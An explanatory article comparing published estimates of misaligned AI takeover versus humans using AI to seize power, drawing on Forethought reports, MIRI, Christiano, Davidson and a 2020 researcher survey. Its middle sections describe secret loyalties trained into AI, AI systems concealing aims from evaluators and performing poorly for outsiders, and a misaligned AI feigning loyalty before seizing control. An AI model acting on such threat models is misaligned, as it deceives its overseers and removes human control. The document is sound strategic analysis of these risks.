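# How AI Risk Views Divide Probability Between AI Takeover and Human Power Grabs

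## What counts as AI takeover and what counts as a human power grab

Several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. Many researchers worry that if these companies succeed, most of humanity could permanently lose its say over the future. These researchers disagree about who would then be in control. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the world for their own ends, against the wishes of the people who built or run them. In a human power grab, one person or a small group uses AI to gain illegitimate and lasting control over a country or the world, and the AI does what they want.

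Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers mean it to pursue. Intent alignment is the kind in which AI does whatever the people controlling it want, so an intent-aligned system could serve a tyrant. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and takeoff speed is how fast AI gets there from roughly human ability. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, expect takeoff to be quick. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem* that AI went from never beating the worst professional Go players to never losing to the best in about a year.

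People who take both outcomes seriously fall roughly into three camps. On the pessimistic alignment view, superintelligence built with methods like today's would almost certainly escape human control, so anyone would have little chance of using it to rule. On the parity view, AI takeover and power grabs are about equally likely. On the misuse-centred view, harm done by people through AI is more likely than AI takeover. Misuse also includes terrorism and cybercrime, so people who hold this view don't necessarily think power grabs are likely.

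### Two accounts in three steps

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long report from a research organisation that studies AI strategy. They treat the two dangers as near copies of each other:

| Step | AI takeover | Power grab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People build superhuman AI | People build superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
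| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Doubt that superhuman AI will arrive lowers both probabilities but barely changes their ratio. Most of the disagreement is about step 2. Its two entries can both apply, because a small group can believe that it controls an AI when it doesn't.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales lays out the usual argument for why a misaligned AI would want power, though he doesn't fully accept it. Some AI systems will choose their actions to promote a goal, either because designers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. Power, meaning money, technology and control over infrastructure, helps with almost any goal, so almost any such system has a reason to acquire it, and usually a reason to acquire more. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because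 people will act to reduce the risk.

The motive for a human power grab is easy to explain. As Davidson said in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), plenty of people want more power, and AI development by default puts a lot of it in very few hands. It is harder to explain how they would get away with it. Coups are rare in established democracies because a coup leader needs other people's cooperation. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid shooting each other, so the plotters must convince each unit that all the others have already gone along. This is why plotters capture radio stations and why a minority can win. In a country like the United States, soldiers' expectations help protect the constitution, since they are loyal to it and expect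 other soldiers to be.

A power grab doesn't have to involve military force. In an executive coup, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own office, as happened in Venezuela, and it can be hard to say when the old order ended. Davidson adds a newer possibility, a coup by an AI company. A power grab can also be illegitimate without being illegal. Davidson thinks current US law might well permit military robots that obey the president, although the constitution's drafters clearly meant to limit that kind of control. Some cases are hard to call even illegitimate. An interview with Hadshar by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes a future without a coup in which voters willingly elect whoever offers the best handouts, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Forecasters have to judge whether that future counts as a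 power grab, and few say what they decided.

### What AI adds to a coup

Forethought's April 2025 report lists three things that advanced AI would change. All three changes would require AI well beyond what existed then.

One route to a human power grab is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist. AI systems that obey only the leader remove that check. The report describes the army as the most worrying case. In one scenario, the military is rushing to buy robots because of a threat from a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. Davidson notes that such a plan needs neither secrecy nor brilliant strategy, because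 the head of state acts openly and claims good reasons for what he does. It may be enough for a tenth of the robots to be loyal to him if the rest do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Once in control, he can replace strikers with machines, and then his own allies.

The report also describes secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. A chief executive whose AI research systems already obey only him could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would build it into the one after, and so on, without any other human needing to know, until systems with that loyalty were running weapons.

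Building a secret loyalty into an AI is technically much harder than openly demanding obedience. A company would have to hide the loyalty even from tests that nobody has invented yet, because someone might examine a stored copy of the model five years later. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, added that a company that has taught an AI to conceal its aims from outsiders ought to worry that the AI is concealing other aims from the company. Davidson was not persuaded, because the company can coach its AI to pass the outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself that the AI has never been coached on. He expects secret loyalties to become feasible earlier than unaided scheming by AI, because a huge AI workforce can work out in advance how to beat each test, whereas a scheming system has to do so alone and on the spot. He conceded that a company already afraid of misalignment would hesitate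 to push its AI into the armed forces, and that this offers some hope.

Someone could also seize power through exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. Rising costs, or a government decision to merge AI projects on security grounds, could leave one or two projects at the frontier. Companies already use new models internally for months before release. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a lead of some months could become an enormous gap in ability, which is one reason takeoff speed matters here. Inside the leading project, a chief executive or senior official could demand unmonitored use of models that nobody else is allowed to use. The report estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system. Whoever directed that workforce could use it to plan political strategy, break into military computers, or design and build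 weapons in factories with no human staff to raise the alarm.

The three reinforce one another. Exclusive access to the best AI researchers makes a secret loyalty easier to hide. A secretly loyal AI can also create exclusive access by working at full capability for its master and performing poorly for everybody else. A misaligned AI could exploit most of the same opportunities. It could hack the same weapons and pass its aims on to its successors in the same way, but no human would be directing it.

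### The takeover-to-grab ratio

The takeover-to-grab ratio is the probability of AI takeover divided by the probability of a power grab, for the same period and scale:

ratio = P(AI takeover) ÷ P(power grab)

Someone who gives AI takeover a 12% probability and a human power grab 6% has a takeover-to-power-grab ratio of 2. The ratio is near 1 on the parity view and very high on the pessimistic alignment view.

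People seldom state both probabilities on the same terms. Suppose a forecaster gives a 12% chance of AI takeover and a 6% chance of a human power grab. Both figures cover the whole world this century and assume nothing about alignment, and she counts a power grab only if it leaves fewer than 25 people in charge. A reader might see her 12% but take her power-grab figure from another article, where she held the same beliefs but stated the figure on different terms.

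| Terms of the power-grab figure | Power grab | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world, this century, fewer than 25 rulers | 6% | 2 |
| The same, but by 2035 | 2% | 6 |
| The same, but in at least one country | 24% | 0.5 |
| The same, but with up to a thousand rulers | 8% | 1.5 |
| The same, but assuming researchers solve alignment | 12% | 1 |

The numbers are invented. Still, the apparent ratio runs from 0.5 to 6, and she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

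Adjusting estimates for different time periods is easy, but adjusting them for scale is harder because no fixed factor converts a figure for one country into a figure for the world. Davidson thinks countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, face a very large risk of an executive coup, since their leaders already hold much of the power they would need. AI might merely entrench the existing regime there. But if a coup happened in the country that leads in AI, its leaders might be able to go on to dominate the rest of the world.

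Some definitions of power concentration include only severe outcomes. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs require that AI enable a few actors to acquire power, that those actors use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the result be so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A coup that collapses after five years would not count. Forecasters also differ on how few the rulers must be. Hadshar notes in *New 80k problem profile*, a post about her 80,000 Hours article on the subject, that some people worry mainly about one ruler or a small number, while others include hundreds or thousands with unchecked power.

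The definition of AI takeover has the same problem. Bales separates three things that AI takeover could do to people. Domination is illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation takes away their ability to build decent lives, including their ability to get food and shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer shape the course of civilisation, whether through democracy or through the whims of one dictator. Only disenfranchisement cleanly separates AI takeover from a human power grab, since a dictator can dominate and incapacitate people too. Disenfranchisement could also happen while everyone stays alive and comfortable, so someone's published probability of extinction from AI may be well below their probability of AI takeover.

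The ratio deliberately leaves out how bad each outcome would be. A person with a ratio of 1 who thinks AI takeover would be ten times as bad as a human power grab should treat AI takeover as ten times the problem. Davidson leans toward thinking human takeover would be worse. He argued in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that humans may be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely of AI, and that today's AI systems behave rather well.

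The condition attached to an estimate probably causes the most confusion. The forecaster in the table gives alignment an even chance of being solved, and she thinks lasting power grabs happen only if it is. Her 12% estimate for power grabs if alignment is solved therefore becomes 6% overall. But AI takeover has a probability near zero if alignment is solved, so her ratio of AI takeover to power grabs under that condition is also near zero, as is the ratio of the gloomiest alignment pessimist. Readers can't work out the overall split from a conditional probability like this one (the probability of an event assuming something else is true) without also knowing the odds on alignment. Some writers state their conditions. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will control the future, given that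 superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved.

### The dictator who only thinks he rules

Davidson argued on AXRP that a leader can attempt an AI-enabled coup without anyone having solved alignment, because he only has to believe that someone has. In his example, a president believes the army's AI is loyal to him, but it is misaligned and hiding it. The AI carries out his coup, puts him in power, and later replaces him.

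A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that announced the report, gave a sharper version of the case. In it, the AI systems are practically certain to end up in control after the coup, but they keep the leader in place for now because he is convenient for international politics, and he believes he is in charge. Is that a human takeover or an AI takeover?

How forecasters classify figureheads can greatly change the ratio of AI takeovers to human power grabs. Suppose that, out of a hundred imagined futures, AI systems openly seize control in ten, a dictator really rules in five, and there is a figurehead of this sort in another five. If figureheads count as AI takeover, the ratio is 15 to 5, or 3. If they count as power grabs, it is 10 to 10, or 1. If they count as both, it is 15 to 10, or 1.5. Two people who agree about all hundred futures can therefore publish ratios of 3 and 1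 and appear to hold different views.

Both definitions at the start of this section require lasting control, so the figurehead case is an AI takeover, because only the machines' control lasts. A short forecasting period makes the case harder to classify. If the estimate runs to 2035 and the machines get rid of the president in 2040, the outcome looks like an ordinary dictatorship at the deadline, and a forecaster would have to say whether she is counting who holds office then or who will eventually prevail. Classification is harder still if the AI systems never remove him and simply shape what he believes and wants. Bales does not class that kind of influence as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. The phrase "ends of their own" gives a usable test: if the president's decisions keep serving the machines' aims, the machines have taken over, though it might be impossible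 for outsiders to apply this test.

The classification also changes what we can infer from a successful coup. The same participant argued that a coup leader has to trust AI with the means of seizing power and can't easily have humans monitor it, because most humans oppose him. If the AI then hands power back to him, alignment was probably in good shape. A power grab is therefore evidence that AI takeover was unlikely anyway, but only if figureheads count as AI takeovers. If they count as power grabs, AI takeover may well follow the coup. Another participant doubted that the evidence would be strong, since misaligned AI that found humans useful for taking over the United States might still find them useful for a while afterward. A leader kept on for that reason would seem to be a figurehead, and in the first months after a coup he would be very hard to tell apart from a real dictator.

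The distinction between AI takeover and a human power grab matters when someone has to choose a countermeasure. Audits that search AI systems for hidden aims should help against both dangers, but a participant in the forum discussion guessed that merging all frontier work into one central project would make power grabs more likely and misalignment less likely. A government considering that merger therefore needs some idea of how likely each danger is relative to the other. Hadshar reports that some people think the distinction isn't worth drawing, because most takeover scenarios involve both humans and AI seeking power and because most of the value of the future is lost either way. The first reason is a fair description of how events would look at the time.

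### When nobody holds control

In a third possibility, neither a small group nor a scheming AI takes charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. As AI replaces people at work, in government and as companions, that need fades, and people could permanently lose their influence without any coordinated power grab. Estimates of "power concentration" sometimes include futures in which economic forces empower a few people who never set out to rule, and these futures are hard to separate from gradual disempowerment. Such an estimate can be larger than the same person's estimate for power grabs, and using it in the ratio makes AI takeover look less likely, relative to power grabs, than that person believes.

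## Published estimates from the three camps

People who publish a probability of disaster from AI usually give a single number, either for extinction or for any very bad outcome. Bensinger and colleagues quote two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks: a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, on another occasion, an existential risk of more than 50%. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts the chance of doom at about 12%. Readers can't tell from such numbers how the risk divides between AI takeover and human power grabs, but a handful of people have given more detail.

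| Who | When | AI takeover | Human figure | What the human figure covers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI researchers | Aug 2025 | The expected outcome; no percentage | None | – | Very high (inferred) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Sept 2025 | The default; no percentage | None | – | About 2 or more (inferred) |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 22% | At most 24% | Mass death without a takeover (9%), other irreversible failures (15%) | At least 0.9 |
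| Paul Christiano | Nov 2026 | Around 10% within a year; about 50% within three years at full speed | None | – | None |
| Forum reply to Christiano | 2023 | 24% | About 7% | Catastrophic misuse, such as new weapons | At least 3.4, ignoring an unclassified third |
| Tom Davidson | Aug 2025 | About 10% | About 10% | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | About 1, but the scales differ |
| Reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 or later | 2.6% | About 8% | All other extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI | At least 0.3 |
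| Commenter on gradual disempowerment | 2025 or later | 10% | About 40% | Power concentration, loss of democracy and gradual disempowerment | At least 0.25 |

Where the last column gives a minimum, the human figure includes harms other than power grabs, so the true ratio is probably higher.

### MIRI and Kokotajlo

Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger and colleagues called human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They gave no percentage for this and no estimate for power grabs, so readers have to infer the ratio between the two. If they mean 95%, the remaining 5% includes both good outcomes and power grabs, so extinction is at least 19 times as likely as a power grab.

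That ratio assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. The same researchers think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe, and a world that stopped short of superintelligence might still have AI good enough to help a would-be dictator. Suppose governments have a 40% chance of stopping superintelligence, and the probability of a power grab is 15% if they succeed and 2% if they fail. If the probability of takeover is 95% when governments fail, the overall probabilities are 57% for takeover and about 7% for power grabs. The overall ratio is then about 8, compared with nearly 50 in the worlds where governments fail. These numbers are made up to illustrate how even a committed pessimist's overall ratio could be much lower than the rhetoric suggests.

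Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project and wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described AI takeover followed by human extinction as the default. He gave odds of roughly 25–30% to a better future, in which countries agree to limit AI development, check each other's chips, and choose the values of the most powerful systems democratically. He doesn't seem to have published how he splits the remaining 70–75%, but if by "default" he means more likely than not, at most 25% is left for power grabs and all other failures, and his ratio of AI takeover to power grabs is at least 2.

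Kokotajlo worries about concentrated power. He expects one to five companies to each run roughly a million copies of their smartest few systems, so that about ten artificial minds decide almost everything. Whoever chose the values of those minds would have enormous power, but he thinks nobody can choose them right now because alignment is unsolved. On this view, a human power grab requires a technical advance that may never come, which explains how someone can fear dictatorship and still put most of the probability on AI takeover.

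Kokotajlo's timeline has since shortened. In September 2025, his median date for human-level AI was 2029. In Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a probability above 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, his opponent, gave about 20%. Kokotajlo's shorter timeline makes the danger more urgent, but we can't infer from it how he divides the probability between AI takeover and human power grabs.

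### Christiano in 2023

Paul Christiano is harder to place in one of the three camps. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In 2023 he divided his risk estimate into enough parts to set an upper limit on the probability of a human power grab. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows those parts.

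| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones that do | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total: humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 46% |

The total covers the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano's examples for the last 15% are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments.

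A power grab could count toward that 15% as a permanent dystopia, or toward the 9% if the people seizing power killed most of the population. Together these make 24%, so Christiano's ratio was at least 22 ÷ 24, or about 0.9. The ratio could be that low only if he thought nearly every war, terrorist attack and bout of collective madness in his 24% was part of a power grab. A more natural guess is that power grabs were a third of the 15% and none of the 9%, which would make their probability 5% and the ratio 4.4.

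The ceiling may not cover every power grab. If a small group seized lasting power and then governed well, Christiano might not have counted that as an irreversible mess, and it would not appear in the table.

Christiano told readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% the next. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that. He had thought least about the figures for harm done by humans, which supply the denominator of the ratio.

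In the discussion under his post, he also rejected the certainty of the pessimistic alignment view, writing that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would turn out to be and that the arguments for takeover as a strong default hadn't persuaded him. He put the probability of takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, and at 15% with the efforts he actually expected.

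Another forecaster replied to Christiano with a different breakdown, based on a race between solving alignment and AI becoming able to take over the world. The forecaster gave alignment a 60% chance of finishing first and misuse a 10% chance of ruining the future, then set aside a third of all probability for outcomes that fit none of the categories. That left 24% for AI takeover and 31% for doom of any kind, so misuse accounted for about 7%. Power grabs can't be more than that 7% unless some of them fall in the unclassified third. The forecaster was less worried than Christiano about catastrophes other than takeover, arguing that the world is robust and that derailing it would take active effort. This argument is weaker for power grabs than for accidents, because a power grab is an active effort.

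### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano's recent statements are much more alarming, and they concern only AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the first of three lectures Christiano gave in Toronto in November. He opened with what he called the most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He said the risk is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but he hoped that governments would slow development and that the real figure was therefore lower.

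Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. His definition therefore seems to include cases where a dictator only thinks he rules.

A week later, in Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline of Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) is slightly more precise than his phrase, which, taken literally, would also fit a figure of 5%. He added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. Constantin also reports that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not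 for OpenAI's board.

Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If an AI takeover in that year would require superintelligence, a takeover risk above 10% implies a risk above 30% once superintelligence exists. Christiano could believe the risk is 40% or 90%, but nothing he said commits him to the near-certainty of MIRI's pessimistic alignment view.

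Christiano's coin flip of 2026 and his 24% ceiling of 2023 rest on different conditions, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that his ratio is now at least 2. The coin flip covers three years and assumes full speed, while the 24% covers ten years after a certain level of AI and assumes realistic precautions. His view of power grabs may have changed too. The coin flip is better compared with the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover, which is about the same number. The conditions still differ, and the newer figure covers a shorter period, but much of the apparent change may be in when he expects the danger. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar observation in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, where he thinks Christiano might have described much the same world a decade ago, apart from the timing.

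### Davidson and the parity view

Tom Davidson has given a figure for each danger. On AXRP in August 2025, Daniel Filan asked him how likely the United States was to suffer an AI-enabled coup. Davidson said 10%, called the number "very made up", and added that his rough probability for AI takeover was about the same. While explaining his reasoning, he wondered whether the coup figure should be higher, since both a company and a head of state could attempt one.

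The apparent ratio is 1, but it compares a coup in one country with what is presumably a takeover of the whole world. Davidson gave no deadline for either. Comparing them at the same scale requires estimating how often a coup in the United States would lead to control of the world, and how much risk other countries add.

Davidson thinks a United States without a coup probably wouldn't dominate other countries, even if it led in AI, because many groups share power there and some care about democracy, trade or particular allies. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down and spread the benefits. A dictator could end that competition and make every company charge other countries extortionate prices, and those countries would have nowhere else to buy powerful AI. Davidson also thinks someone who stages a coup is likely to be more aggressive than most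 leaders.

If half of American coups led to control of the world and other countries added two percentage points, a worldwide power grab would have a probability of 7%, and the ratio would be 1.4. If only a fifth of the coups went that far and other countries added one point, the probability would be 3% and the ratio 3.3. Counting a coup in any country would instead lower the ratio, probably to well below 1, because Davidson considers the risk in Russia and China very large. His numbers support the parity view only when a coup in one country is compared with an AI takeover of the whole world.

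nonplus's worldwide estimate for power grabs, 23%, assumes that researchers solve alignment, so it can't fill the gap. The philosopher Will MacAskill takes both dangers seriously but doesn't give a ratio between them. He puts the existential risk from AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and lists human coups and concentration of power among several other threats on the same level, without a number. Because his takeover range is so wide and he gives no figure for power grabs, his views are compatible with almost any ratio.

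### The misuse-centred view

The lowest figure for AI takeover in the table comes from a blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The reviewer puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, and the chance of AI being used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at "maybe about 8%". The reviewer admits to being a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have looked into the subject.

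The reviewer gets the 2.6% by multiplying five guessed probabilities, one for each step that would have to go wrong, but gives no calculation for the 8%. The reviewer also points out that giving each of the five steps an 80% chance of going wrong would raise the total to about one in three. If the 8% stayed the same, the ratio of the first estimate to the second would rise from 0.3 to about 4. The reviewer's place in the misuse-centred camp therefore depends mostly on optimism about alignment, and much less on any detailed argument that people will do terrible things.

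A commenter in a forum discussion of gradual disempowerment gives more lopsided estimates, with direct AI takeover at 10% and "gradual disempowerment", "extreme power concentration" and loss of democracy at about 40% combined. The commenter puts AI scheming at 20%, but assumes that countermeasures stop some of the schemers from taking over.

The commenter's reasons suggest that a good part of the 40% comes from bad incentives and failures to coordinate rather than power grabs. Another participant had argued that humans will go on owning capital, running governments and choosing what to watch, and can change course if things go badly. The commenter replied that knowing about a problem often isn't enough to fix it. AI companies press on despite the risks because they expect someone else to do so if they stop, and governments do too little about climate change despite detailed scientific reports.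 The commenter also argued that AI could acquire influence through people who lend it a bank account and a legal identity.

So it isn't clear that either person thinks power grabs are more likely than AI takeover. For the reviewer to think so, power grabs would have to make up about a third of the 8%, with engineered pandemics, wars and everything else sharing the rest. For the commenter, they would have to make up a quarter of the 40%, which is quite possible, since the commenter explicitly names extreme power concentration. Still, citing these two people as evidence that dictators are a bigger threat than rogue AI overstates what their estimates show.

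A participant in the forum discussion put the probability of concentrated power close to 1 if China wins the AI race, and lower if the United States does, because China is already a one-party state. This outcome would count as a power grab if China's rulers used AI to gain control of other countries, but not if they only kept the power they already have at home. Another participant objected that a country with a decisive military advantage will treat others according to that advantage and its own needs, whatever its form of government. If so, the estimate for the United States should also be high.

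### Which outcome would be worse

Because the takeover-to-grab ratio leaves out severity, comparing the importance of the two dangers takes one more factor:

relative importance of AI takeover = takeover-to-grab ratio × (badness of AI takeover ÷ badness of a power grab)

For someone with a ratio of 19, a power grab would have to be 19 times as bad as AI takeover to matter equally. If AI takeover means extinction and the loss of everything valuable in the future, only a dictatorship far worse than extinction could be that bad. Arguments about severity are therefore unlikely to change MIRI's view much, but they determine which risk matters more for someone with a ratio near 1, like Davidson.

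Davidson's essay for Forethought on this question begins by comparing an average AI with an average human. He thinks the AI would behave better by human standards. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers reward AI models for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor a model's behavior and, to some extent, its thinking far more closely than any society monitors its members.

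Average humans don't take over the world, and presumably average AI systems don't either, so Davidson asks what we would learn about a human or an AI from its seizing power. We know roughly how much human values vary, but much less about the values of future AI, so an AI that took over might have values far worse than we expected on average. Davidson accepts that this makes AI takeover more worrying, but he thinks people exaggerate the concern, because an AI that seizes power has shown above all that it lacks corrigibility, which means accepting human correction and control. Attempts to give it good goals could have partly worked even though attempts to make it corrigible failed. It might then pursue things that people recognise as good, without their permission.

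Humans who seize power are also a selected group, and Davidson expects them to score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. He concedes that such people often do harm to get ahead, so a ruler with complete security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to hurt anyone and might behave better. But sadism and vengefulness, which he considers less likely in AI, would remain.

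Davidson also expects an AI ruler to avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, for example when exchanging threats with rivals, because an AI would have to be extremely smart to take over. But a human who listened to AI advisers could do equally well.

Davidson himself identifies what may be the biggest weakness in the argument. Companies are running short of internet text, and a growing share of training consists of tasks such as programming, which software can score automatically. Such training rewards a model for making steady progress, using resources well and skipping whatever the task doesn't require, but not for kindness. An AI with such drives might use the future for something that has almost no value to people. He suggests training a programming model inside a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and occasionally grading how well it treats them.

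Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the Forethought essay that Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it's hard. He expected the trend toward rewarding models for results to make it harder. Davidson objected that the difficulty of alignment affects how likely AI takeover is, whereas his essay was about how bad it would be. Hubinger answered that the difficulty affects both. If he's right, a forecaster who becomes more pessimistic about alignment should raise both factors in the formula above, her takeover-to-grab ratio and her estimate of how bad AI takeover would be. A modest disagreement about alignment can then become a very large one about priorities.

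Other critics doubted that AI would care about recognisably human things. One pointed out that systems trained with rewards often learn goals their trainers didn't intend. For example, an image classifier meant to find tumours had learned to find the measuring rulers in the pictures. Someone else replied that this doesn't quite contradict Davidson, since people understand what it means to look for rulers. The critic agreed, but still suspected that mistaken goals will become harder for humans to understand as systems grow more complex.

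The same critic argued that AI takeover is much more likely than a human power grab to end in extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead. The critic's opponent answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors spared people partly because they needed soldiers, workers and allies. A ruler who could replace anyone with a machine would need none of them, and might kill most of the population while sparing a favoured group. The critic replied that most human desires involve other people, so even a tyrant who wants the world to cower needs living people, and that a world with survivors can still recover. The strength of this reply depends on whether a tyrant would be equally happy with artificial subjects, which the two disagreed about.

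People also disagree about whether humans would survive an AI takeover. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill most people within ten years at 11%, half of his total for takeover. He thought survival was plausible mainly because AI systems might care about humans a little. Wells reports that in Toronto Christiano called it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that even if they lived, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty". MIRI expects extinction. People use the term "AI takeover" for all of these outcomes, though the amount of harm differs greatly.

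In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leaned towards thinking that human takeover would be worse. After reading his arguments, one commenter concluded, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would probably be better. The commenter had often heard the question discussed at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with extreme suffering, and thought that various people had already considered it and reached the same conclusion. Neither Davidson nor the commenter gave a probability.

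Much also depends on which humans would get the AI. One participant imagined a company that refuses to use its best model for AI research because of safety worries, but fails to protect the model from theft. Whoever ended up with it would be willing and able to break into a large company or a government. The participant expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover. If the company kept the model secure, the people in control would be a much better selection of humanity, and the argument would no longer hold.

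## Surveys that ask researchers to divide the risk

The estimates in the previous section come from people who chose to publish them, and those people may be unusual. A survey can put the same question to many researchers. Only one survey seems to have asked researchers to divide the probability of an AI disaster among AI takeover, misuse and other causes. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett collected the answers in August 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reported them in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021).

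### The 2021 scenario survey

The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, at MIRI, Open Philanthropy and other organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and give the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible, with a sixth option for anything else. The second and third scenarios came from an earlier essay by Paul Christiano.

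| Scenario | What happens | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control | 16% |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | 18% |
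| War | AI leads to or worsens a war between humans, who cause the catastrophe deliberately | 15–18% |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI, outside a war of that kind | 15–18% |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The median answers were lower than the means, at 10–12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The median total for the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AI takes control, was 50%. The three separate medians add up to at most 37.5%, but the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. For example, if three researchers each put 50% on a different takeover scenario and nothing on the other two, the median for each scenario is zero, but the median total is 50%.

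Unlike an estimate that assumes alignment is solved, an estimate that assumes a catastrophe doesn't distort the takeover-to-grab ratio much. The condition raises both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

P(takeover | catastrophe) ÷ P(power grab | catastrophe) = P(takeover) ÷ P(power grab)

This calculation works only if every takeover and power grab it includes is also an existential catastrophe. A coup in one country probably isn't one, and neither is a world dictatorship that turns out well, so we can learn only about the worst power grabs from the survey.

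According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post based on the full, unpublished paper, the survey's median respondent put the overall probability of catastrophe at about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying that 10% by the shares above gives very roughly 5% for AI takeover and a little under 2% for misuse.

The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" included any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this covers a nuclear war in 2050 that aligned AI would have prevented but nobody had built. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made that clear, and one respondent remembered being unsure how to treat them. Respondents who included them would have put more probability on war and less on takeover, though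 the researchers' best guess was that few people thought of such cases.

### From six scenarios to one ratio

Means can be added across scenarios, so they are the better starting point for a ratio. Clarke and colleagues reported a mean between 15% and 18% for each of the five scenarios, which implies 30–36% for war and misuse together. A later post about takeover scenarios, drawing on a preprint of the full paper, gave 49% for the three takeover scenarios, 25% for "other" and only 26% for war and misuse.

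Rounding could account for about one point of that difference. The rest probably comes from how the later post calculated its figure, because 26% is what remains after subtracting 49% and 25% from 100%. The means in the table add up to at least 105%, so subtracting from 100% would give too low a figure. Totals could easily exceed 100% if some respondents counted the same catastrophe under two headings, and the researchers listed overlap between the scenarios among the survey's limitations.

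| What counts as the human side | Human share | Takeover share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 15–18% | 50% | 2.8–3.3 |
| War and misuse, from the original means | 30–36% | 50% | 1.4–1.7 |
| War and misuse, from the later post | 26% | 49% | 1.9 |
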